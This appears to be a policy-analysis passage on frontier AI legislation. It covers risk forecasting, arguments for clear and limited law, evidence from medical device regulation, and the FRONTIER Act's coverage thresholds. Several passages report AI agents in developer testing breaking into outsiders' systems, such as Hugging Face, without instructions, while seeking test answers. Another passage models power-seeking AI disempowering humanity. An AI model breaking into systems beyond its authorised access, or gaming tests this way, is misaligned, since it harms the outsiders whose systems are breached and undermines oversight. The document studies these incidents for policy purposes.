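One way to estimate future harm is to ask people to forecast it. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The discussions barely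 narrowed the gap, which suggests that the two groups disagreed about something more fundamental than the facts they had exchanged. Their forecasts also predate every model in this section.

Another method is to break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for the period up to 2070:

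| Step | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
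| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The first four steps alone give about 14% for damage above $1 trillion, which is closer to what legislators have in mind. Multiplying the steps makes the argument easy to inspect but compounds disagreement. Other researchers who reviewed the work gave overall figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%. This uncertainty carries over to the models in the previous section, since Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction and Gan a 75% risk of catastrophe.

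The last method extrapolates from small losses to large ones. In many kinds of accident, the chance that a loss exceeds some size x falls off roughly as a power of x:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents cause 20 incidents a year that each cost outsiders at least $1 million. If α is 1, an incident costing more than $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would happen about once in 50 years. If α is 2, it would happen once in 50,000 years, and if α is 0.5, about every 19 months.

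The estimate therefore depends heavily on α, which is hard to measure from a short record. Even with exact figures for 20 losses and an estimated α of 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. An α of 0.6 implies a billion-dollar incident every three years, while 1.4 implies one every 800 years. The real record is far worse, with only a handful of incidents and almost no published loss figures. The formula also assumes that next year's agents will resemble last year's, which is doubtful while their hacking skills are improving so quickly.

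### Small losses and large risks

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that little evidence supports the externality argument. The known direct losses from the two OpenAI incidents are some staff time, some replaced credentials and some data that nobody has shown to be personal. Both incidents happened during OpenAI's own testing and research, with safeguards reduced, and neither involved a customer using a finished product.

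OpenAI may have lost more than its victims did. It accepted slower research while it tightened its controls and locked away the prototype, and a Fortune (2026) headline in August put the cost of the bad publicity in the millions. In the precaution model, a developer that bears most of the losses from an accident already has good reason to prevent it.

I would be a mistake, though, to rely on bad publicity, because it only works when outsiders learn whose model was responsible.

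It took five days and an admission from OpenAI for Hugging Face to find out. Services Australia and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure would probably never have known if the developers had not searched their records and come forward. The developers deserve credit for that, but it also shows that a company that preferred not to look would face little pressure to do so.

The more important reply is that these incidents can show how prepared a country is for larger ones. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, written by the prime minister's department, concludes that the Medicare breach mattered more for what it exposed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects. The department expects more incidents, as does OpenAI.

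Carlsmith's method helps to show how strong this reply is. Suppose that in 2025 somebody had put the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster at 0.1%, partly because they saw only a 10% chance that an agent would break into an outsider's systems without instructions to do so. Agents have now done this several times. If that person raises the 10% to 100% and changes nothing else, their estimate of disaster rises tenfold, to 1%. But the incidents are much weaker evidence about the later steps, from a break-in to mass casualties or enormous damage. The agents were seeking test answers and spending data, and neither goal required large-scale damage. A sceptic who had always doubted the later steps therefore has little reason to change their mind.

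The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. Even if the chance were 10% a year, four years would pass without one about two times in three. A catastrophe that is far too unlikely to have been expected by now could still have a higher expected cost than every incident to date. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million, as much as Delangue asked OpenAI to provide.

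The best evidence for narrowing the disagreement would be a record of incidents between these extremes, including the harm each one caused and how close it came to causing more. Developers hold most of that information. PM&C recommends that Australia consider requiring them to report it within a fixed time.

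## The argument that clear, limited law helps development

The danger from frontier AI is still hard to measure, and a legislature that overestimates it can also do harm. Companies may decide not to build useful models, and officials may keep new powers long after the reason for them has gone. People who favour clear and limited law make four main claims: that companies invest more when they can predict the law, that officials know too little to direct a fast-changing technology, that early rules preserve early mistakes, and that wide discretion invites abuse. A legislator can accept some of these claims and reject others, and they do not all support the same kind of law.

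### Predictable law and investment

In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Hayek (1944) describes a free country as one whose government is "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". People who know how officials will use their powers can plan accordingly. He compares general rules to signposts, which help travellers wherever they are going, and contrasts them with orders that tell each traveller which road to take.

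Kogelmann (2026), in *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law*, finds four requirements in Hayek's work: laws should be public, clear, stable and equally applied. A duty such as "Do not release an unreasonably dangerous model" could be public, stable and equally applied, but it would not be clear, because a company would learn what it meant only when an official or a court decided. Hayek warned about words like "fair" and "reasonable" because they leave the decision in each case to whoever applies the law.

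Lawyers call a vaguer duty like this a standard, and they call it a rule if the legislature settles its content in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule is usually more expensive to write, since somebody has to work out beforehand what it should require. A standard is usually more expensive to use, because companies have to guess how a court will apply it and the court then has to do so. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, so clarity can help safety as well as investment.

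Whether a rule is worth writing depends partly on how often people will use it. Suppose a good testing rule costs $20 million to write, while using a standard instead adds $1 million in legal advice and disputes to each model release. The rule pays for itself after 20 releases, which five developers with four releases a year each would reach in a year. If testing methods change so quickly that the rule lasts only six months, it covers only 10 releases and the standard is cheaper. Speed limits avoid this problem because millions of drivers can use the same one for decades.

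However, legal bills are small compared with the investment that an unclear law can delay. Suppose a model costs $2.5 billion to build and will earn $4 billion if the company can release it immediately, $3 billion after a four-week government review, and $2 billion after an eight-week one. These figures are invented, but earnings could plausibly fall that fast. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains in his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink.

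If the company knows that the review will take four weeks, it expects a profit of $0.5 billion and invests. Now suppose instead that the government has not decided, and that no delay and an eight-week review are equally likely. The average delay is still four weeks. The company can invest now, or it can spend $0.1 billion on waiting until it knows the rule:

- Invest now: ½ × $4bn + ½ × $2bn − $2.5bn = $0.5bn
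- Wait: ½ × ($4bn − $2.5bn) + ½ × $0 − $0.1bn = $0.65bn

Waiting is better because the company can avoid a $0.5 billion loss by dropping the project if the review turns out to take eight weeks. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth $0.25 billion on average, and the company will wait as long as it costs less than that.

Under this uncertainty, the company expects to make $0.65 billion, more than it would if a four-week review were certain. But the uncertainty hurts its customers, who get the model late if the government decides against a review and never get it if the government decides to hold one.

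The result also depends on the worse outcome being bad enough to stop the project. If the review could take either two weeks or six, and each week still cost $0.25 billion, the company would at worst break even, so it would have no reason to wait. It would also invest immediately if waiting would let a rival take more than $0.3 billion of the model's earnings. Without a rival, waiting gains the company an average of $0.15 billion, which is $0.25 billion less the $0.1 billion cost of waiting. The threshold is twice that gain because the company would lose the earnings only if it went on to build the model, which happens half the time. So where developers are racing one another, unclear law may delay less investment than the example suggests.

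Unclear law might also hold back careful companies more than others. In *Stuck in translation* (2023), an interview study of digital health, some participants argued that pharmaceutical companies, which they thought had stricter internal checks, were holding back and leaving more of the field to start-ups. Participants also reported that many innovators launched products without first contacting a regulator. These are impressions from one industry, but if frontier AI followed a similar pattern, legal uncertainty would delay the careful developers most.

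Kogelmann finds Hayek's argument forceful but points out a gap in it. Markets upset plans too. The car ruined people who had trained to drive horse-drawn carriages, much as a sudden change in the law might have. If the point of the rule of law is to protect people's plans, Hayek should have wanted government to restrain markets as well. Kogelmann rejects the common reply that legal upheaval does more economic damage than market upheaval. He prefers John Stuart Mill's view that people live well by using their creative powers, which open markets and predictable law both allow.

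AI developers upset other people's plans. Kogelmann's examples include radiologists and lawyers whose training may lose its value. A developer therefore cannot ask for protection simply because it has made plans. It has a better case if it can argue that predictable law will let it create something valuable, but a legislature may then reasonably ask how valuable it is and who else will bear the risk.

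### What officials can know

Hayek also argued that government should set general rules and leave the rest to the people involved in each situation, because only they fully know its circumstances. An official who tried to take every circumstance into account would have to decide each case as it arose, and nobody could predict the result.

Frontier developers know a great deal that officials do not, such as how they trained a model and where its safeguards tend to fail. Ball argues that nobody, including the developers, yet knows what good safety practice looks like, and that developers will learn this only through use. His example is Anthropic's Fable model, which the company released with very tight restrictions on some kinds of requests. He thinks experience with large numbers of users would probably have shown Anthropic how to make the model more useful without making it less safe.

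Learning from use works well when mistakes are small and a company can correct them. If a safeguard blocks a harmless chemistry question, a student is annoyed and the developer adjusts it. If the safeguard fails to block a request for help with a biological weapon, the developer also learns from the mistake, but other people may die as a result. Ball's argument therefore supports releasing models widely where the likely errors are small and correctable, and supports it much less for capabilities where a single error could be catastrophic.

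According to the externality argument, a developer may also be the best judge of how to make its own systems safer and still have too little incentive to spend enough on it. Hayek was writing about knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. In frontier AI, five or ten companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and a government can require them to hand some of it over. Ball also accepts that officials know more than developers do about foreign hackers who might try to steal a model. His point is strongest against letting officials choose a company's technical methods and weakest against requiring the company to report what it has found.

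### Early rules that outlast their reasons

Legislators have often misjudged where a technology was going. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two examples. Congress tried to regulate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the threshold.

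Ball worries that people get used to a bad rule and build around it. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. For example, he does not want the law to assume how developers will achieve continual learning, the ability of a model to acquire new skills after its release. If they do it by letting a model process far more text at once, regulators can treat it much as they treat current models. If the model instead changes its own parameters during use, it will no longer be the same model that was tested before release.

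His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued for starting early. A legislature that waits until a danger is obvious may not have time to set up an agency, while one that starts sooner can see how its rules work and revise them. Wiblin also doubted that a calmer time to legislate would ever come, since the technology keeps changing. Winter and Bullock agree with Ball about premature rules but share Wiblin's concern about time. They argue that governments need years to recruit experts and arrange secure testing, so they should spend heavily on that now and impose few substantive duties until the risks are clearer.

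Ball has changed his mind as the evidence changed. He opposed SB 1047, partly because he was unsure how serious the risks were. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, and he concluded from it that dangerous capabilities were closer than he had thought. He later supported SB 53, a milder successor. He also makes an exception for dangers that people understand well in advance. For instance, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption now in general use, and he thinks the government was right to prepare new standards before anyone had built one.

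The damage from an early mistake depends on the kind of rule. If a reporting duty proves useless, companies waste some staff time and the legislature can repeal it. A ban on a type of model is harder to correct, because it prevents the experience that might show it was a mistake. The risk of lock-in is therefore a good reason to begin with duties that produce information and to give stronger rules an expiry date.

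There is also a case for letting somebody update the law, although this conflicts with the demand for stability. Winter and Bullock would have an agency define "frontier model", because it can revise the definition faster than a legislature can. They acknowledge that this transfers power to unelected officials. A legislature can reduce the conflict by fixing when and how the definition may change, for example once a year with six months' notice. Developers could then plan around the timetable even if they could not predict the new definition.

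### Discretion and state power

An official can act lawfully and still act arbitrarily. Hayek's example is a statute that lets a board do as it pleases. Everything the board does is then legal, but nobody can predict what it will do. He thought officials could not be impartial if they could see which particular people a decision would help, and that general rules worked partly because the people who wrote them did not know who would benefit.

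This kind of ignorance is almost impossible with frontier AI, because both the legislator and the official who enforces the law can name every company it is likely to bind. Government is also a customer of these companies and wants their models for defence. If an official can delay a model that cost billions, the company has a strong reason to agree to requests unrelated to safety.

Ball's larger fear is a state monopoly of advanced AI. He expects national-security agencies to try to keep the best frontier models for themselves and for people they trust once they understand what the models can do, and he cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an early sign. He calls such a monopoly "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, because it would be an instrument of tyranny and everyone else would lose the benefits.

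Ball recognises that companies, as well as governments, could gain too much power. He told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* uses this worry to criticise free-market liberals in general. They distrust governments that try to remake society from above, yet several leaders of the AI industry expect their own products to do that. Ball replied by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, much of which was "done to people rather than by them" but which he thinks turned out for the better. He conceded that a reasonable person living through it might have opposed it.

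If private power is also a danger, the case for restricting officials supports limits on how they act, such as a ban on using safety powers for other purposes, but it does not show that they should have few responsibilities.

### Evidence on regulation and innovation

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on what approval costs innovators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies may sell them. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) used 30 years of FDA data to compare approval times for the first device of a kind with those for later ones. The first device took 34% longer, or 7.2 months. By a rough calculation, that extra delay cost a company at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first with a device, which fits the idea that firms with little cash find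 delay harder to bear.

The novelty of a technology did little to explain how long medical device approval took, but publishing objective guidelines shortened it considerably. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern distinguishes uncertainty about how a new technology works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. An agency can remove the second kind by publishing what an application must contain, while still requiring approval.

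That finding probably applies to AI better than the length of the delay does. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the extra wait is 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. A four-week review would use up a similar share of an AI model's five-month lead over its rivals. But if every rival faced the same review, each company's lead would start later and might last just as long. Stern also compares early and late applicants under a single approval system, so her results cannot show whether AI would be better off without an approval system.

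Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to that question by studying what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes. For Class III, the riskiest, companies generally need clinical evidence and spend an average of $75 million. For Class II, they usually show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and with a delay of ten months. For Class I, they generally only have to register. Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved down a class with similar types that it left alone, before and after each change. The two groups followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the rule change caused the later difference.

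| Change | Innovation | Competition and prices | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | Patents and new device submissions up by 140% to 337% | First-time entrants up 600%; no clear change in prices | No consistent change; a possible rise in hospitalisations |
| Class II to I | Patents up 62%, but not clearly so against the best-matched devices | First-time entrants up 72%; prices of related procedures down 32% | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

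Some of the percentages start from very small numbers. Before the change, a typical Class III device type had eight patents and one new submission a year, and a first-time entrant about once in ten years. Fiedler discusses an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, and puts the increase at 15 patents a year and describes the evidence on harm after the move from Class III to II as mixed and somewhat noisy. The increase in innovation is still large, but it was uneven. New submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of the FDA and by about 50% among those with the most, so strict approval seems to have protected established companies.

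Rogers attributes the fall in hospitalisations after deregulation mainly to the courts. When a device moved to Class I, its maker could no longer defend itself against a lawsuit by pointing to the FDA's clearance, so pressure from lawsuits took the place of pressure from the regulator. Safety improved most among large firms, which had more to lose in court. Rogers found no improvement in safety after a later round of deregulation, in 2015, which involved devices whose makers had never had that defence.

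The effect of looser rules also depended on the age of the technology. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II made reported incidents more serious until the type had been on the market for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to I, the figure was about 63 years. Before that, engineers were still discovering how the devices could fail. Chatbots built on large language models are only a few years old, and new frontier models replace old ones within months. The study therefore supports relaxing AI rules once developers and officials understand a kind of system, but it gives little support for having no rules at the start.

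Evidence from riskier devices supports the same conclusion. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit, weighing better information against slower access. They could not distinguish American policy from this optimum, but found that the European Union, where approval was more lenient, could have gained from more testing.

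Governments can also reduce the cost of testing without requiring less of it. A patent's term runs while a European regulator assesses the device, so a longer assessment leaves less time to profit from the patent. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) reports a model in which three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. The review also notes that, until recently, claims that delays under the EU's device rules reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts, a weakness that AI developers' warnings about delay share.

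*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French firms near the size of 50 employees, at which their duties under labour law increase sharply. A firm with 48 employees has less reason to develop a successful product if success would push it past that threshold. The share of firms that innovated fell just below 50 employees, and those firms also responded less to growing demand. The paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by a little over 5%, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

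The leading AI developers are already far above any threshold that a legislature is likely to choose, so this effect would mainly apply to smaller companies that were catching up. The study does not estimate how many accidents the rules might have prevented, because the rules did not cover dangerous products. It does show that even a clear rule can discourage growth.

### Ball and Thierer on how little law is enough

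Ball says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He rejects laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation, along with pauses in development and taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. He also doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. He makes an exception for rules against catastrophic misuse, such as using an advanced model to help attack hospitals or power stations.

Ball gives four reasons for the exception. Catastrophes are terrible, and protecting people from them is a basic purpose of the state. Developers also have little financial reason to prevent the worst ones, which could cost far more than the company is worth. His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will intervene anyway once models can serve as weapons. He therefore thinks people who distrust the state should define its role while they still can. He would do so by putting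 private auditors, licensed by government, between officials and developers.

This argument is as much about politics as safety. Ball thinks that libertarians who deny the risks gain only a little time before a frightened government acts without agreed limits. In June 2026, when the administration was restricting individual models, he complained that nobody, including the officials who granted permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He compared the situation to the early 2020s, when even committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency business came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

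In his June essay, Ball discloses that OpenAI is his "future (but still not current) employer" and says the essay does not give the company's views. OpenAI gains from fast releases, so his claims about the harm from delay need support from people without such a connection. But his general position predates the job. He began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024 and proposed private oversight bodies about 18 months before the essay.

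Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, would give government a smaller role. Winter and Bullock describe his "permissionless innovation" as an approach in which officials enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards. They take its appeal seriously, since they think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap, clean electricity could have prevented.

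But they also point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They think people who want no new law for AI usually assume, often without saying so, that AI will never become powerful enough to need one. A supporter of Thierer could answer that hacking and murder are already crimes. Ball told 80,000 Hours that this is little comfort after a pandemic, when the victims' only remedy might be to sue the terrorist.

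Ball also argues that existing law can be burdensome or unclear. He calls much of it confusing or outdated, and he particularly dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how a company designed its software. Under Thierer's approach, developers would avoid new statutes, but such cases would continue, and a developer might not know what the courts required of it until someone sued.

### Clear law can be strict, and companies can work around it

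Predictability is an argument for clear law, and clear law may require a lot. Hayek himself wrote that factory laws and building regulations do not conflict with liberal principles if government means them to be permanent and does not use them to favour or harm particular people, though they might be wise or unwise in a given case. Kogelmann quotes another passage in which Hayek accepts that a law can satisfy the rule of law and still be "stupid or harmful".

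In the investment example, the company would never build the model under a fixed eight-week review, even though it could predict the delay perfectly. It would readily invest under a fixed four-week review, despite losing $1 billion in revenue compared with immediate release. Anyone who wants the shorter review, or none, has to show that officials would learn too little from the extra weeks to justify the loss, and a call for certainty does not show that.

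With fixed rules, companies also know exactly what they can get away with. French firms could stop growing at 49 employees because they knew where the legal threshold was. A developer that knows which questions are in a safety test can train its model to answer them safely, while the model still helps a criminal who phrases the request differently. A broad duty of reasonable care is harder to evade, because a court can ask whether the company knew that rephrased requests still worked.

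Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. A regulator could likewise publish who must take a test, which dangers it covers, how long it will last and what happens after a failure, while changing the questions each time. Developers would be somewhat less certain whether a particular model would pass, but they would know how long the review would take, which was all the company in the example needed to know before investing.

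## Deciding which developers a law covers

A company can plan around a law only if it knows whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish model-based regulation, which attaches duties to models with a certain property, from use-based regulation, which attaches them to particular uses of AI, and entity-based regulation, which attaches them to companies of a certain size. They think frontier rules should rely mainly on company size.

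### Models, uses and companies

Use-based law can address harms that don't involve frontier models, such as a bank using a small, old model to reject loan applicants. It is much less effective against dangers that arise before a model has customers. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law that covered only customers would not have applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators would have to predict uses nobody has thought of yet.

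A model-based law puts the burden on the developer, which knows the model best. Ideally it would cover models based on their dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. But experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, and a developer would have a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the model under the law.

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for danger. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the measure once worked well because, for several years, more compute reliably produced more capable models. Training also required scarce chips, so officials could track the chips to find out who was likely to build the next such model.

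Entity-based law avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and add software to them, so a law that required a report on every new model would have to define which of these changes create a new model. If the reporting duty falls on the company instead, the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

### The case against counting compute

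California's SB 1047 at first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its supporters wanted to cover the generation after GPT-4 and Claude 3, though no research showed that danger began at that threshold. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, the bill would come to cover ordinary models, so an amendment limited it to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

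The cost condition would have raised the compute threshold automatically as computing got cheaper. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, $100 million buys 10²⁶. If the price then halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶, and the law no longer covers models trained with an amount of compute between those two figures, even though they are no safer than before.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main criticism is that training compute was becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, for example, does better on many tasks when it uses more computation to answer a question, and that computation does not count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A developer can also run hundreds of small models on one task. Each would fall below the threshold, but together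 they might be as dangerous as one large model.

Compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a training run, 1 × 10²⁵ to repeat part of it after a hardware failure, 1 × 10²⁵ on an experimental technique that brings no improvement, and 4 × 10²⁵ to have another model write training material. The total is 6 × 10²⁵ if only the main run counts and 1.2 × 10²⁶ if everything does, so the same model could fall above or below a threshold of 10²⁶. Two states with identical thresholds might count differently. Counting becomes harder still if models keep learning after release, because some of the computation used to serve customers would also be training.

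This uncertainty lets developers keep a model just under the threshold by choosing a convenient way to count. Officials who suspected this would have to investigate how the company trained its models, which would use scarce experts' time without making anyone safer. A statute can settle many of these questions by defining its terms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the definitions would last when training methods change so quickly.

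They conceded in July 2025 that they expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold a legislature set, which would reduce the risk of missing them.

### Frontier models below the line

Evidence from Anthropic now puts that concession in doubt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

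The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, the later stage where a developer rewards a model for good answers. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), passes on a clarification saying so. The claim covers only "most" models, though, and a commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more. Ball and Ramakrishnan's expectation may therefore hold for the strongest models but fail for those just behind them.

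Kaplan's data also support the view that pretraining explains less of a model's ability than it used to. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, though differences in how Anthropic ran the tests make the scores inexact. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. A coverage threshold that ignored reinforcement learning would create the same incentive.

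The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, avoids that mistake by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. But it sets the threshold at 10²⁶, so by Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be "frontier models" under the bill.

Anthropic would probably still be a "frontier developer". The bill applies that term to any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" even a single model above the threshold, and the company keeps that status even if its later models fall below the threshold.

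Those later models would still escape the most important duties, even though the earlier qualifying model keeps the company under the law. The safety plan that the bill requires has to apply to each "frontier model", and a model below 10²⁶ operations is not one, whoever made it. The Commerce Department's emergency power to halt a model has the same limit. Under a design that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, training one large model would make the developer answerable for all its risky activities, which would close this gap.

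A law that covers a company can still fail to cover a particular event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not think the Hugging Face breach met the reporting threshold in SB 53, the milder law that succeeded SB 1047.

### Two companies under the bill's tiers

The July bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers. The lowest includes any company that has trained a model above the threshold. A company becomes a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It becomes "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Companies check whether they meet these conditions on the first day of every month. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. Companies in the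 lowest tier must report on new models, and those in the highest must also undergo continuing outside assessment.

Here is how the bill would treat two invented companies:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model so far | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Newest model | 6 × 10²⁵ operations | 8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue over 36 months | $400 million | $60 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $2.8 billion | $12 billion |
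| Status under the bill | Large frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

Alder has to write a safety plan, but the plan does not have to cover its newest model. If Alder cut its spending to $200 million a year, it would remain a frontier developer but would leave the large tier within three years, as the expensive years dropped out of the calculation.

Birch spends more than four times as much as Alder and has a newer model that used more compute, yet it has no obligations under the law. If it trained a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, it would move directly into the top tier. A company in Birch's position has a strong reason to stop just below the threshold, or to count its operations in a way that keeps the total below it.

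The revenue condition creates another gap. If Alder had taken in $40 million instead of $400 million, it would fall to the lowest tier despite having the same models and spending. Investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells much, and low revenue doesn't make its experiments safer.

The proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would catch more of these cases. It would cover models above 10²⁵ operations if the company earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A laboratory with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research and development. The lower compute threshold would also cover both companies' newest models, if Alder spent enough to qualify. Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* considered company size alone, mentioning annual revenue of around $100 million,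 or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

### What a spending test misses

A test based only on spending would bring Birch under the law no matter how it counted its operations. It would also be simpler to run, since companies already keep accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a test to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

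A company might try to avoid being covered by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one to prevent similar tricks in banking and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The FRONTIER Act also adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates. But read literally, the July definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, which could leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

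The harder problem is a dangerous model that costs little to develop. A small company might spend a few million dollars adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to give it detailed knowledge of pathogens. No plausible spending threshold would cover that company, because one low enough to do so would also cover thousands of harmless businesses and leave officials less time for the dangerous ones.

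A spending test can also cover a company whose models are all safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition reduces this problem by counting only research on general-purpose models, so a carmaker's work on automatic braking would not count. The law would still cover a cautious frontier developer, partly by design, because officials cannot know its models are safe until they have some information about them.

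How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Suppose a reporting duty costs a company $2 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm if the company has a dangerous model. The duty is worth imposing on any company with more than a 0.5% chance of having one. If a review before release costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, the chance has to exceed 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why one threshold is unlikely to suit every duty.

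California may soon cover more developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would cover developers whose cheap models escape a size test, but the standards would have to be light enough for a start-up to meet, or vary with the risk.

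### Who may move the line

A threshold fixed in the statute lets developers plan but goes out of date, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency revise it. A legislature that agrees with them still has to decide how much freedom to give the agency.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials considerable freedom to decide which models pose systemic risk. As Caputo explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are high enough. The Commission could therefore designate a model like o1-mini, but the developer could not tell from the threshold whether it would. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption would, because it is the only definite cutoff and the EU's AI Office has few staff.

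The FRONTIER Act allows much less discretion. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision, and give at least 180 days' notice of any change. But the official could only raise the thresholds. This protects companies from an agency that wants to extend its reach, but it doesn't prevent favouritism. For example, raising the top tier's spending threshold to $15 billion would take a company that had spent $12 billion out of that tier.

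The restriction also conflicts with the bill's own aim. The official is supposed to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to follow the leading companies as their training runs grow, or if experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless.

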